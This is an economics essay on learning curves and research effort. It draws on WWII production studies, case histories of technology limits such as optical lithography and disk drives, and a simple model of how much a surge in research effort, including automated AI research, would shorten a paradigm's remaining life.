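In peacetime, researchers can rarely separate the effects of time and production, because both usually increase so steadily. American military production in the Second World War is an exception. Defence spending rose almost 30-fold between 1940 and 1942, and the United States made about two thirds of the equipment that the two sides produced. Output then levelled off and fell before the war ended, so experience grew much more slowly in the last years than in the first.

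Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, treated this surge as a natural experiment, meaning an event that changes one possible cause for reasons unrelated to the result. Low costs can cause high production in peacetime because they attract buyers, but during the war the armed forces bought what they needed to fight. An Army review board wrote in 1943 that "the criterion is not low costs but victory". The government had 12 criteria for placing contracts in 1940, including price. In March 1942 it replaced them with three, which ranked speed of delivery first and left out price.

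An ordinary learning curve is unreliable even when buyers ignore price. In Nordhaus's example of an industry where production has no effect on cost, an analyst who left out the time trend would still find a learning rate of 16%, compared with 13% when buyers respond to price. Separating the effects of production and time also requires production to speed up and slow down, as it did during the war.

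### The Ford armoured car

Ford began making the M-20 armoured car in May 1943 and reached a peak of 400 a month in September. Output dropped sharply by the following spring and later recovered only partly. The labour needed per car still fell more or less continuously. It forms a roughly straight line when plotted against cumulative production on logarithmic axes.

Economies of scale cannot easily explain this, because lower output should have raised the labour per car. Experience and calendar time could both explain it, since both kept increasing, but they imply different rates of improvement. Suppose a factory with a learning rate of 20% has made 1,000 cars. If it makes 400 more in the next month, its experience grows by 40% and its cost per car falls by about 10%. If it makes only 100 more, its cost per car falls by about 3%. Under a Moore-type law, the cost falls by the same percentage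 in both cases.

The records for a single product are too short and noisy to measure this difference well, so Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer assembled three much larger datasets.

### Splitting the fall in cost

The first set contains 152 monthly series on labour hours per unit. Of these, 124 cover aircraft, 23 cover Ford products (mostly vehicles) and five cover ships. The second set has unit costs for 523 military products, from guns to clothing, but only at two dates each, often August 1942 and August 1945. Greenwald found these costs in a formerly classified handbook in the US National Archives. The third set consists of monthly price indices for contracts placed by branches of the War Department between January 1942 and August 1945.

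For the monthly series, Lafond and colleagues related each month's change in cost to that month's change in experience:

Δln C = −h − w·Δln Z + random error

Δ is the change since the previous month and, as before, C is cost, Z is cumulative production and w is the learning exponent. The time trend h is the monthly rate at which cost would fall if experience stopped growing. For products with costs recorded on only two dates, they used the change between those dates and the number of months between them. They assumed all the products in a dataset had the same w and h, so that differences between products could help separate the effect of experience from that of time.

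Dividing h by the average monthly fall in cost gives the share of the decline that the equation attributes to time. It attributes the rest to experience.

| Records | Learning exponent (w) | Learning rate | Monthly fall due to time (h) | Share of decline due to time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour hours per unit | 0.217 | 14% | 2.2% | 33% |
| Unit costs | 0.055 | 4% | 0.4% | 60% |
| Contract prices | 0.106 | 7% | 0.4% | 54% |

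Adding monthly output to the equation made little difference, so they found no convincing evidence of economies of scale. They concluded that experience and time contributed roughly equally. The version in the Journal of Economic History, *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), has the same conclusion, and its online appendix gives the same 33% share for labour hours.

An ordinary learning curve fitted to the labour data gives a learning rate of 20%, the same as Theodore Wright's. Using monthly changes instead of levels lowers the rate to 16%, and adding the time trend lowers it to 14%. Experience still has an effect, but a smaller one than the 20% rate implies.

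The equal split between experience and time is specific to the war and would not hold for every surge. The contribution of experience is w multiplied by the growth rate of cumulative production, which averaged 20% a month in the labour data. If production had grown by 2% a month, close to the 25% a year of a fast-growing peacetime industry, time would account for about 84% of the decline with the same w and h.

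The estimates of w and h are therefore more useful than the shares for judging what a surge would do. In the contract data, cumulative production grew by 3.5% a month and prices fell by about 0.8% a month. If cumulative production had grown twice as fast, the equation implies that prices would have fallen by about 1.1% a month, which is about one and a half times as fast. Under a pure Wright-type law they would have fallen twice as fast, and under a Moore-type law the rate would not have changed.

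### How firm the estimates are

Time and experience were easier to separate in these data than in most, but they were still correlated, at 0.59 for unit costs, 0.81 for labour hours and 0.86 for contract prices. In Lieberman's data on chemicals, the corresponding correlations were all above 0.9.

The contract prices provide the weakest evidence. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2021) left out the Quartermaster branch, which bought ordinary goods such as clothing, because its prices rose. For the remaining seven series, neither experience nor time had a statistically significant effect when the equation included both. In the online appendix, they also gave each branch its own time trend, and the estimated effect of experience disappeared. The same change barely affected the results for labour hours.

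The results also depended on how the researchers measured experience. When they replaced current experience with the previous month's, w fell by half, to 0.109, and h rose to 3.6% a month, which would raise time's share from a third to about half. Allowing experience to depreciate, as Benkard did for Lockheed, raised time's share to 46%. However, w stayed at about 0.22 when they used the previous month's experience only to predict the current month's, a standard way to reduce errors from output appearing on both sides of an equation.

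For the other two datasets, Lafond and colleagues also had to estimate how much relevant experience manufacturers had before the war. American factories had built about 62,000 aircraft by then and built about 296,000 during it, so they credited each model with prior experience equal to 21% of its wartime production. This method is rough for a new model, which might share little with the biplanes of the 1920s. An error of a factor of two would not change the main conclusion for contract prices. But if the true pre-war figures were a twentieth of the estimates, the time trend would account for the entire fall in prices. The researchers thought a systematic error of more than a factor of five was highly unlikely.

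The cause of the time trend is also unclear. The trend is a fall in labour hours of 2.2% a month, or 23% a year, and general scientific progress could hardly have been that fast. It probably includes the effects of wartime changes such as new machinery and better management, some of which the surge in orders may have brought about. If it did, w understates how much the surge as a whole sped up improvement, and h overstates how much improvement would have come with time alone.

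### When Boeing cut back

Mishina studied one of the best-documented wartime factories, Boeing's Plant No. 2 in Seattle, which built the B-17 bomber. Direct labour per airframe fell from 142,837 hours in September 1941 to 15,316 by August 1944. An ordinary learning curve with a learning rate of 28% fits the whole record fairly well.

But the plant's output peaked at 362 planes in March 1944, and the following month Boeing began converting it to make a larger bomber, the B-29. In December 1944 the plant delivered only 100 B-17s, and each took 21,357 hours of labour, 39% more than in August. Cumulative production and elapsed time both kept increasing, so neither a Wright-type nor a Moore-type law can explain why the labour per plane rose.

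Mishina proposed a third measure of experience, the highest monthly output the plant had ever reached. This measure rises only when output exceeds its previous peak, and stays constant during a cutback. An equation using it, together with current output and capital per labour hour, left smaller systematic errors than equations using time or cumulative production. When Mishina included both the highest output and cumulative production, the effect of cumulative production almost vanished. He called this process of improving by reaching new levels of output "learning by stretching".

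The plant's history makes this plausible. Boeing had equipped it to make 75 planes a month, and almost all the investment was complete by the end of 1942. The number of direct workers had peaked in February 1942, and many experienced workers had since left or become supervisors. To build more planes in the same space, managers had to move each one through the building faster. They divided the bomber into more subassemblies, so that more people could work on it at once, and reduced the time spent reworking parts that did not fit. The average time a plane spent in the plant fell from about a month and a half in late 1942 to half a month in 1944.

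The cutback is harder to interpret. Mishina attributed the extra labour in late 1944 to the loss of scale. In his preferred equation, cutting output from 362 planes to 100 raises labour per plane by about 41%, other things being equal. He acknowledged that the conversion to the B-29 might have caused enough confusion to hide continued learning. Labour per plane also kept falling for five months after output peaked in March. The highest-output measure cannot explain this fall by itself, because it stopped rising at the peak.

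The labour needed to build each Ford M-20 kept falling during a similar drop in output, and Lafond and colleagues reported that Mishina's rejection of cumulative production did not generalise to their data. The B-17 case is a reason not to assume that every extra unit brings the same kind of experience, but it comes from only one plant, where the cutback coincided with a major disruption.

### Capital and quality in the shipyards

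Economists have often used the Liberty ships, cargo vessels that American yards built in large numbers to a standard design, as an example of learning by doing. Thompson used records in the National Archives to measure the yards' physical capital and the quality of their ships, both of which were missing from earlier studies. Including capital substantially changed the estimated rate of learning. In the 1997 draft, Thompson measured quality at Calship, one of the largest yards, by the probability that a ship would develop fractures serious enough to endanger its crew. Quality fell as output per worker rose, so some of the apparent improvement came from building worse ships.

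The largest estimate of learning from the war comes from labour hours, which fell by 6.6% a month on average, while unit costs and contract prices fell by only 0.8%. Part of the gap arises because aircraft, which improved unusually quickly, dominate the labour data. But a shipyard that buys cranes and welding machines also uses fewer hours for each ship, even if its workers and managers learn nothing, and its total cost falls by less because it has to pay for the equipment. Unit costs and contract prices are therefore a better guide to how much cheaper production became.

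Management also differed between yards. Lafond and colleagues cite a 1945 study by Searle, which found that rates of cost reduction varied more between yards than between types of ship built in the same yard. Neither the number of ships built nor the date explains such differences.

### Improvement under pressure

Battlefield needs determined how many bombers the country ordered, but officials chose which plants would build them and tended to pick those they expected to deliver quickly. A plant that was becoming more productive for some other reason could therefore get more orders, and an analyst would mistake its productivity for the result of experience. Ilzetzki (2023), in *Learning by Necessity*, found clear signs of this bias in ordinary learning regressions for aircraft plants. The bias is a particular concern for the labour data of Lafond and colleagues, most of which come from aircraft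 plants.

Ilzetzki avoided the problem by predicting each plant's output from the national output of all other plants making the same broad type of aircraft. If the Army wanted more fighters, for example, orders rose at every fighter plant, whether or not that plant was improving. The data covered 61 plants and 83 models. Ilzetzki measured productivity as the number of aircraft a plant produced from given amounts of labour and capital, adjusted for how intensively it used its capital. This measure also reduces the problem that Thompson found in the shipyards, because extra output from added machines does not count as higher productivity.

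On average, a 1% increase in demand raised productivity by about a third of a percent. The gains over the following year were 60–100% larger in plants that were running close to capacity at the start of the war. Managers in those plants had little room to meet new orders by adding shifts or using idle machines, so they had more reason to find better methods. Some evidence suggests that they were more likely to replace custom building with production lines. They also moved about 10% of their production hours to outside plants within six months of a rise in demand, and were better at limiting absenteeism. The 2024 version in the American Economic Review, *Learning by Necessity*, reaches the same main conclusions.

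This is the strongest evidence from the war that a surge in demand causes faster improvement, but it weakens the case for cumulative production as a measure of progress. Two plants that had each built 1,000 planes could have improved by different amounts, depending on how far their orders exceeded what they could comfortably make. Boeing's plant, which eventually produced almost five times its planned output, fits the same pattern. Building the same number of planes slowly might have brought much less improvement, because nobody would have needed to change how the factory worked.

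### Research, frozen designs and a short war

The war increased research as well as production, but Lafond and colleagues could not find monthly figures on research for individual products. Their data therefore cannot show what would happen if research surged and production did not. If research lowered costs, and grew along with both time and experience, their estimates of w and h each include some of its effect. They thought this was unlikely to drive their results, because military research often aimed at better weapons, which could cost more to make.

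Mass production also required fairly stable designs. Boeing froze the basic design of the B-17 with the E version, after building only 134 of the 6,981 planes it eventually made. It still made more than 1,500 engineering changes, but most were requested from the battlefield, and few made the plane easier to build. Military centres fitted many weapons after the aircraft left the factory, so production lines could keep making standard planes. Magee and colleagues expected experience curves to work best in such conditions, so experience might explain a smaller share of progress in an industry that keeps replacing its designs.

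Contracts may have had the opposite effect, lowering the estimated gains from experience. The government often reimbursed a manufacturer's costs and added a fee, or renegotiated the price afterwards to limit profits. A company that found a cheaper method might therefore keep little of the saving, although it could hope for further orders. Firms in a competitive market would have had a stronger reason to use their experience to cut costs.

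The longest monthly series covers a little over five years, and most are much shorter. In that time a factory can become far more efficient at making a particular product, but engineers usually can't exhaust the possibilities of a basic technology. Boeing learned to build a B-17 with about a tenth of the original labour, but its production records don't measure how much better a heavy bomber could become.

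## Whether a paradigm ends after a number of years or an amount of effort

Evidence on how fast a technology improves does not settle when its paradigm ends, or vice versa. Practice at building the B-17, for example, did not change what its piston engines could do. Henderson's *Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary* (1994) cites a history of aviation in which engineers foresaw the limits of piston engines from basic physics.

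Whatever determines how fast a technology improves also determines when its paradigm ends, but only if performance has a fixed ceiling. Suppose a technology can become at most ten times better than it is now. If it improves by 10% a year whatever anyone does, it reaches the ceiling in about 24 years. If performance is instead proportional to cumulative research, it reaches the ceiling when that total has grown tenfold, which might take five years or 24, depending on the pace of research. However, ceilings can move, and many paradigms end before reaching one.

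### Three endings

A paradigm can end because engineers approach a physical limit, because further improvements cost more than they are worth, or because a successor takes over.

Chemists got closer to the maximum yield of phthalic anhydride from naphthalene only through their own work. If a physical limit like this stays fixed, the end of the paradigm should therefore depend on effort rather than years. Henderson also describes a looser kind of limit proposed by Devendra Sahal, who thought that engineers improve a design mostly by changing its scale or adding complexity, until it becomes too large, too small or too complicated to work. When a design reaches that point also depends on how much work engineers have done, though better parts or tools could make a complicated design manageable again.

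When improvements become too costly, the end depends on prices as well as effort. In the idea production function with λ = 1, performance A and cumulative research effort E are related by

A^β ≈ βθE

Improving performance by a small proportion x then takes about x·A^β/θ units of effort. Suppose that each unit costs p, and that the improvement is worth v·x to the people paying for it. Research stops being worthwhile when p·A^β/θ = v. Combining the two equations gives the total effort the paradigm absorbs before that point:

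E = v/(βp)

If research becomes half as expensive, the paradigm absorbs twice as much of it. The total amount of money, v/β, stays fixed, but this changes if buyers start to value improvements more. American coal plants may have stopped improving for this kind of reason. Years matter here only because fuel prices, wages and demand change over time.

Chipmaking could also end this way. According to *Limits of Lithography* (2001), an abstract from Bell Labs, manufacturers kept the cost of printing a silicon wafer roughly constant while greatly increasing the number of transistors on each chip. If that cost had risen as fast as the number of transistors, finer printing would have stopped making transistors cheaper, even if the industry was still far from any physical limit.

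The arrival of a successor depends mainly on work done outside the old paradigm. Engineers working within the old paradigm do not control when it ends, so calendar time may describe its end better than their effort does. Their effort can still postpone the end. According to *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation* (Sood, James and colleagues, 2012), liquid crystal displays first outperformed cathode ray tubes in 1996. Sony kept investing in the tubes, which regained the lead for a few years before losing it for good in 2001. Henderson mentions that iceboxes, steam locomotives and gas lighting also improved late, when refrigerators, diesel engines and electric light began to compete with them.

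Effort on a successor also does not guarantee that it will take over. Pease recounts that engineers used electron beams to draw lines less than 100 nanometres wide in 1960 and a 10-nanometre feature in 1963. In the 1970s and 1980s, several chipmakers spent many millions of dollars on electron beams and X-rays as replacements for printing with light. Both had better resolution than light, but neither displaced it. Pease concludes that a new technology must be ten times better than an established one to replace it.

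Buyers also need the systems around a new technology to be in place before they can switch. Knowledge at Wharton's *What Makes Emerging Technologies Click* describes research by Rahul Kapoor and Ron Adner, who studied the pace of substitution by looking at both competing technologies and the systems around them. A surge of research on the successor alone might leave those systems unchanged.

### Disk drives and self-fulfilling forecasts

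Clayton Christensen's 1992 study of disk drives is one of the few that directly compared calendar time and effort as measures. Recording density, the amount of data stored per unit area of disk, rose by 34% a year from 1970 to 1989, or about 260-fold in total. It showed no S-curve when plotted against years, and showed rising returns when plotted against the industry's revenue, which Christensen used as a proxy for effort.

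If density grew by a larger percentage each year than revenue did, we would expect rising returns. Each further dollar of revenue then goes with a larger gain in density than the last, so the curve bends upwards. Revenue is also a rough proxy for research effort, since companies can change the share they spend on research. Still, the industry was not close to exhaustion on either measure.

Individual components showed a different pattern. Companies disagreed about how much the same component could be improved, and the levels at which its performance flattened out differed between companies by nearly a factor of ten. Schilling and Esmundo (2009), in *Technology S-curves in renewable energy alternatives*, retell the best-known case. In 1979, IBM thought it had reached the highest density possible with ferrite-oxide technology and moved to thin films, which had more potential. Hitachi and Fujitsu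 stayed with ferrite oxide and eventually reached eight times the density that IBM had thought was the limit.

A plot of IBM's record against time would make ferrite oxide look exhausted, but IBM had stopped trying to improve it. Because the company forecast a limit, it stopped the work that could have proved the forecast wrong. If every company had shared IBM's view, ferrite oxide would have levelled off across the industry, and a historian would have had no obvious reason to doubt that it had reached its limit.

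Unlike a plot against years, a plot against cumulative effort can show whether such a plateau comes from exhaustion or withdrawn effort. If engineers keep working and achieve nothing, the curve continues to the right as a flat line. If they stop working, the points for later years pile up in one place because the total no longer grows. The effort plot cannot show what further work would have achieved.

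IBM's decision may still have been sensible. A company can reasonably leave a component that is not exhausted if it believes the same money would bring more improvement elsewhere. The paradigm then ends for that company while much of its potential remains, and how much effort the company has spent by then depends on how good the alternatives are.

### How the limit of optical lithography moved

Research effort has rarely been measured directly, but it was for optical lithography, which electron beams and X-rays failed to replace. In this method, a machine called an aligner projects a circuit pattern onto a light-sensitive coating on a silicon wafer. Henderson plotted the smallest feature that aligners could print against years and against the cumulative person-years spent developing them. At first glance both plots fit the usual life cycle, with rapid early progress followed by much slower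 and more expensive gains.

Experts had nevertheless been predicting the end of the technology since 1977, and they had physics on their side. The smallest feature that an aligner can focus is

feature size = k·wavelength/NA

NA, the numerical aperture, is a measure of the size of the lens, and k depends on the optics and on the chemistry of the coating. A larger lens prints finer features, but it also reduces the depth of focus, the distance above and below the wafer within which the image stays sharp:

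depth of focus = 0.5·wavelength/NA²

Dividing the second formula by the first gives the ratio of depth of focus to feature size, 0.5/(k·NA). Chipmakers wanted this ratio to be about three, and experts believed that k was about 1, so NA could not exceed about 0.167. They also doubted that wavelengths below about 240 nanometres were practical. These limits implied a smallest possible feature of 1.44 microns (thousandths of a millimetre), and the industry expected X-rays or electron beams to take over before the end of the 1980s.

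The formulas were correct, but the numbers the experts put into them changed. The last row of the table applies the first formula to the others.

| Quantity | Late-1970s assumption | Around 1990 |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical aperture (NA) | 0.167 | 0.43 |
| k | 1.0 | 0.8 in production, below 0.5 in research |
| Smallest feature with 240-nanometre light | 1.44 microns | 0.45 microns in production, below 0.28 in research |

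Lens makers found better designs and production methods, and chemists developed new coatings. Chipmakers learned to work with a smaller depth of focus, so the supposed limit on lens size had partly been a limit on their skill. By 1994, experts had moved the limit to about 0.2 microns, which would allow roughly 50 times as many features on the same area as 1.44 microns. They expected a replacement for optical lithography within three to four years. *Limits of Lithography* stated in 2001 that manufacturers had always printed integrated circuits optically, so that forecast had failed too.

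Henderson argues that decades of small improvements to one design had led engineers to mistake the current performance of lenses and the current needs of customers for permanent facts. Belief in a limit also affected investment. IBM alone invested more than a billion dollars in X-ray lithography.

Much of the work that moved the limit took place outside aligner development, which is a problem for the idea that a paradigm ends after a set amount of effort. The room left for improvement depended on lenses, coatings and customers' factories, so no one could have worked it out by counting the person-years spent on aligners. Some of that outside progress would have continued even if aligner makers had stopped hiring, so calendar time matters even when the end seems to depend on physics.

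### Curves drawn against research spending

Changes in research funding can distort a plot of performance against time. Schilling and Esmundo warned that the curve may not flatten at all while funding keeps growing, so they plotted the performance of four renewable energy technologies, in kilowatt-hours per dollar, against cumulative government research spending. Their cost estimates covered 1980 to 2005, and their spending figures covered nine countries from 1974.

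The average cost of electricity from concentrating solar plants, which use mirrors to collect heat, fell by 13% a year in the 1980s but by only 2% a year between 1990 and 2005. On a plot against time, the technology looks nearly exhausted after 1990. But governments had also sharply cut their research on it, so the later points are bunched together on a plot against research spending. Schilling and Esmundo thought that the technology had gone through one complete S-curve and might be starting another. The slowdown therefore seems to reflect both lower returns and less research, though the data cannot show how much each contributed.

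To estimate how far wind and geothermal power could go, they fitted an S-curve of the form

y = L/(1 + a·exp(−bR))

Here y is performance, R is cumulative research spending, L is the limit, and a and b are constants. They tested how well various values of L fitted the data. For wind, a limit of 50 kilowatt-hours per dollar fitted well. This was about two and a half times the best performance so far, and the curve came close to it after about $6 billion of research. For geothermal power they used a limit of 276, about ten times the best performance so far, which the curve approached after about $16 billion. Governments had spent $2.6 billion on wind and $4.1 billion on geothermal power by 2005.

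These are effort budgets stated in advance, which makes them unusually useful, but the data barely support them. On this curve, each further dollar of research raises performance by a proportion b(1 − y/L), which is 0.9b when performance is a tenth of the limit and 0.99b when it is a hundredth. Small errors in the cost data could hide this difference, so early data can be used to estimate b but provide hardly any information about L. The fit kept improving as Schilling and Esmundo raised the limit for geothermal and lowered it for wind. They stressed that S-curves are not deterministic, and that the apparent slowdown in wind might come from poor estimates for the latest years.

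Predictions about the near future depend much less on the limit. Geothermal power would become cheaper than fossil fuels after less than $7.5 billion of research if the limit is 276, and after less than $9.8 billion if it is 100. A forecaster can therefore predict roughly what the next few billion dollars of research will achieve while knowing almost nothing about when the paradigm will end.

The shape of the curves also depends on the vertical axis. The table uses the midpoints of the cost estimates that Schilling and Esmundo used, in 2005 prices.

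| Technology | Cost in 1980 (cents per kWh) | Cost in 2005 (cents per kWh) | Gain in kWh per dollar | Factor by which cost fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geothermal | 12.6 | 3.7 | 19.1 | 3.4 |
| Wind | 47.2 | 4.9 | 18.3 | 9.6 |
| Concentrating solar | 76.8 | 13.0 | 6.4 | 5.9 |
| Photovoltaic panels | 115.7 | 24.9 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

Geothermal power gained about six times as many kilowatt-hours per dollar as photovoltaic panels, although the panels improved more in percentage terms. Schilling and Esmundo used the first measure and concluded that the panels were at the very beginning of a slow S-curve, and that governments had underfunded wind and geothermal research compared with solar. In Baumgärtner and Farmer's longer record, solar panels became about 12% cheaper each year from 1990 onwards, so the apparently slow start was a poor predictor of later progress.

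The spending totals also leave out research by companies, an omission that Schilling and Esmundo acknowledged would matter most for established industries. The nine governments spent just under $38 billion on fossil fuel research, while the ten largest listed oil and gas companies spent more than $70 billion. If companies took over research from governments as a technology matured, performance would keep rising while measured effort hardly grew, and returns to research would appear to rise even if they had not.

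Fossil fuels also show that performance per dollar can fall for reasons unrelated to research. Kilowatt-hours per dollar fell in the last years of the record because fuel prices rose, not because engineers had lost any knowledge. The scarcity of an input would have raised costs regardless of how much research was done.

### Steps and long waits

In 2005, Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis found that technologies improved in irregular steps, with periods of no improvement in between, rather than along a single S-curve. Their finding challenges the arguments above, which all assume that progress forms a reasonably smooth curve.

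Sood, James and colleagues turned this into a forecasting model called Step And Wait. They collected data on the best performance available on the market for 25 technologies, including lamps, batteries, printers and displays, covering 804 years in total. The model uses a technology's own history and those of the other technologies to estimate how long it will stay at its current level and how large its next improvement will be.

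They then forecast the last five years of each record. Without using any other information about the technologies, the step-and-wait model had a median error of 0.20 on a logarithmic scale, compared with 0.27 for an S-shaped logistic curve and 0.45 for an exponential. Assuming no change gave an error of 0.24, better than either curve. Five years is much shorter than the life of most paradigms, but the result suggests that a smooth curve can describe a long record well and still forecast the next few years poorly.

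Some technologies go much longer between improvements than others. Magnetic storage improved every 1.25 years on average. Its performance doubled every 28 months, a growth rate of about 35% a year, close to Christensen's figure for disk drives. Gas-discharge lamps averaged 14 years between improvements, and incandescent bulbs almost 20. If improvements in gas-discharge lamps arrived at random at that average rate, about a quarter of the gaps would last 20 years or more. Two decades without progress would therefore be weak evidence that such a technology had run out of improvements.

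When more technologies competed in a market, each also improved in smaller steps and after longer waits. Sood and colleagues had considered that rivals might spur one another on or might divide a limited supply of money, researchers and laboratories. The result favours the second explanation and fits the idea that a technology can stagnate because its researchers have gone elsewhere. It also makes the late improvements in iceboxes and gas lighting look like exceptions, though the 25 technologies are not a random sample either.

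Sood and colleagues listed their lack of data on research spending as a limitation. They counted competing technologies, not researchers, so their model cannot show whether doubling the effort would halve the wait for the next step. If it would, a long wait is a period in which engineers are still looking, and it is better measured in trials than in years. But if the next step depends on a new material from another field, more researchers might have little effect.

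### The effort-budget hypothesis

According to the effort-budget hypothesis, a paradigm is exhausted once it has received a certain amount of effort, however quickly people supply it. The best argument for this is theoretical. In Muth's search model, and in any field with a fixed limit that only research can approach, there is no progress while nobody is working. The evidence that some plateaus came from withdrawn effort also supports the hypothesis. Hitachi and Fujitsu reached eight times the density at which IBM stopped, which would not have happened if the paradigm ended after a fixed number of years.

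A proper test needs a field that people worked on until it was exhausted, a good measure of all the relevant effort, and large changes in the pace of that effort. Each known case lacks at least one of these. Research on phthalic anhydride went on at an almost constant rate. Henderson measured effort on lithography, but the technology had not ended. Funding for concentrating solar changed greatly, but the figures omit company spending, and the technology's costs were still falling in 2005. The chip industry increased its number of researchers 18-fold without exhausting its paradigm, which implies at most that exhausting it would take more effort than the industry had put in.

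Better evidence could come from comparing similar fields, or the same field in countries that did not share their results, where one group worked much faster than the other. If progress levelled off in both groups at about the same cumulative effort but on different dates, that would favour the view that a paradigm ends after a certain amount of effort. Outside progress or a shared physical obstacle would be a more likely cause if both levelled off on about the same date despite very different totals.

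Once a technology has stopped improving, an analyst can always call the amount of research it had absorbed by then its effort budget. That number doesn't explain why the technology stopped improving, because the analyst would have accepted any other number. If the yield of phthalic anhydride had kept rising until 1972, the budget would have been 170 person-years instead of 100. Henderson makes a similar point about optical lithography. If X-rays had replaced it on schedule, later writers could have presented its end as a predictable result of the optical formulas, even though those formulas allowed much finer features.

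An effort budget can explain a plateau only if forecasters specify it beforehand and clearly define the paradigm and the effort that counts. IBM's engineers might have said in 1979 that ferrite oxide was exhausted, but disk drives as a whole continued to improve by about a third each year. Treating each component as a paradigm therefore gives many small budgets, instead of the much larger one for magnetic storage as a whole.

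How people use their effort may matter as much as the amount. *Choosing Technology* (Gans, Kearney and colleagues, 2020) points out a contradiction in the usual account of the S-curve, in which managers treat the curve as a property of the technology even though its shape supposedly comes from their own decision to explore first and exploit what they have learned later. The paper proposes that a technology has a range of possible curves, depending on what its developers choose.

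Their example is two electric car companies that both relied on lithium-ion batteries. Better Place accepted the batteries as they were and built stations where drivers could swap them. It had more than $1 billion of investment but sold fewer than 1,500 cars and went into liquidation in 2013. Tesla began with an expensive sports car and kept developing the batteries, whose cost fell by 90% between 2010 and 2018. The companies differed in many other ways, so the comparison only illustrates the argument. Still, spending on swapping stations did little to use up the battery's potential, and a total that counted both companies' spending equally would poorly measure how much potential remained.

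Effort is thus a better guide than years to how close engineers are to a fixed limit, but a worse guide to where the limit will be after other fields have improved the components, or to when a successor will arrive. Over several decades, as in lithography, those outside changes can matter more than the original limit. They have less time to happen over a few years, so a sudden surge of research confined to one field comes closer to the conditions the effort-budget hypothesis assumes. Even then, if the surge happens because research has become cheaper, people will keep paying for improvements that were once too expensive, and more effort will go into the paradigm before it ends.

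## How far multiplied research effort would shorten a paradigm

To forecast with the effort-budget hypothesis, an analyst has to know how much more effort a paradigm can absorb and how quickly people will supply it. Multiplying research effort by ten rarely cuts the remaining life to a tenth, because effort usually grows over time and a field therefore does most of its remaining work in the last few years before exhaustion.

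### Remaining life under an effort budget

Let B be the effort left in the budget and e the current yearly effort. If effort grows at a continuous rate g, the total spent after T years is

(e/g)·(exp(gT) − 1)

The paradigm is exhausted when this total equals B. Solving for T gives its remaining life:

T = (1/g)·ln(1 + gB/e)

As g approaches zero, T approaches B/e, the budget divided by a constant yearly effort.

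Suppose a paradigm has 15 years left at its normal pace of research. If effort is constant, the total effort still needed to exhaust the paradigm is 15 times the current yearly effort. If effort grows at 0.2 a year, the total is about 95 times the current yearly effort, because effort is much higher in the later years. If effort jumps tenfold now and then continues as before, the paradigm lasts another 1.5 years with constant effort and 5.3 years with growing effort.

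If yearly research effort had grown at a rate of 0.2 a year, it would have risen 20-fold over the 15 years, and the last five years would have used two thirds of the budget. A tenfold jump only raises effort to the level it would have reached in 11.5 years anyway.

If research effort grows exponentially at rate g per year, multiplying it by M puts it ln(M)/g years ahead of its old schedule. The jump can't save more time than that, however much effort the paradigm still requires. For a paradigm with 30 years left, a tenfold jump would cut the remaining time to 18.6 years if effort grew at 0.2 per year, and to three years if effort were otherwise constant.

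Diminishing returns to parallel work further reduce the time saved. With a parallelisation exponent λ of 0.5, ten times as many researchers supply only 3.2 times the effective effort. The normal growth rate of effective effort also halves, from 0.2 to 0.1, so the effort budget for the same 15 years is smaller. After a tenfold jump in researchers, the paradigm then lasts another 7.4 years.

| Jump in research effort | Effort was constant, λ = 1 | Effort was growing at 0.2, λ = 1 | Effort was growing at 0.2, λ = 0.5 |
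|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 years | 15 years | 15 years |
| 2-fold | 7.5 years | 11.8 years | 12.4 years |
| 10-fold | 1.5 years | 5.3 years | 7.4 years |
| 100-fold | 0.15 years | 0.9 years | 3.0 years |

These figures are illustrations. Nobody knows the remaining budget of the current approach to AI, or whether it has one.

Research effort could grow far more than 100-fold. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimated how many automated researchers one leading developer could run. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens (small pieces of text) a day. In tests of AI research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens to do a day of human work. At that rate, OpenAI could run 20 million automated researchers, with a plausible range of 2 million to 200 million. This assumes that expert-level systems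 will cost no more to run than current ones. Leading developers employ thousands of researchers, so even 2 million would be a huge increase.

A thousandfold jump in research effort would shorten a 15-year paradigm to less than six days in the table's first column, and to about a year in its last. Six days is implausible, since researchers would have no time to act on one result before starting the next experiment. For very large jumps, the forecast therefore depends mainly on λ, which we can't determine from past data on gradual growth.

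### A jump in effort or faster growth

The calculations so far assume that effort returns to its old growth rate after the jump. Automation might instead raise the growth rate for years, as each generation of AI takes over more of the work and developers run more copies.

If research effort in the paradigm with 15 years left grew at a rate of 1.0 a year instead of 0.2, increasing 2.7-fold annually, the paradigm would last 4.6 more years without an initial jump in effort. That is less than the 5.3 years left after a tenfold jump with growth still at 0.2. A tenfold jump and the faster growth together would leave 2.4 years.

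The difference is larger for a paradigm with 30 years left, which would last another 7.6 years with the faster growth but 18.6 after the jump. A jump takes a limited number of years off a paradigm's life, while a lasting increase in the growth rate divides a long remaining life by roughly the factor by which the rate rose.

*A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, presents a simple model of research automation. In this model, AI does a share f of research tasks so quickly that they take up no staff time. Staff concentrate on the remaining tasks, so the same number of people can get through 1/(1 − f) times as much work. Automating half the tasks doubles their output, automating 90% multiplies it by 10, and automating 99% by 100.

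METR assumed that AI had automated between 25% and 50% of tasks by January 2026, which corresponds to a multiplier of 1.3 to 2. Its median forecast for 99% automation, which corresponds to a multiplier of 100, is 2032. Reaching 100 in about six and a half years would require an average growth rate of roughly 0.6 a year, on top of any growth in staff. This looks much more like faster growth than a sudden jump. The effect would also be easy to underestimate at first, because going from 98% to 99% doubles the multiplier, just as going from zero to 50% does.

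### When part of the progress comes with time

Some progress may come from other fields whatever a field's own researchers do. Suppose that a technology improves at 0.08 a year and has 15 years left before a fixed ceiling. It can then improve by a total of 0.08 × 15 = 1.2 on a logarithmic scale, or about 3.3-fold. Let h be the part of the yearly rate that comes with time, as in the equation for wartime production, and let the rest be proportional to the growth of cumulative research effort. If that growth becomes four times as fast, the new rate is

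h + 4·(0.08 − h)

| Part of past progress that came with time | New yearly rate | Remaining life |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.08 | 15 years |
| Half | 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.20 | 6 years |
| None | 0.32 | 3.75 years |

These are again illustrations. An even split resembles the estimates for American production in the Second World War, but those estimates concerned factory output and are weak evidence about AI research.

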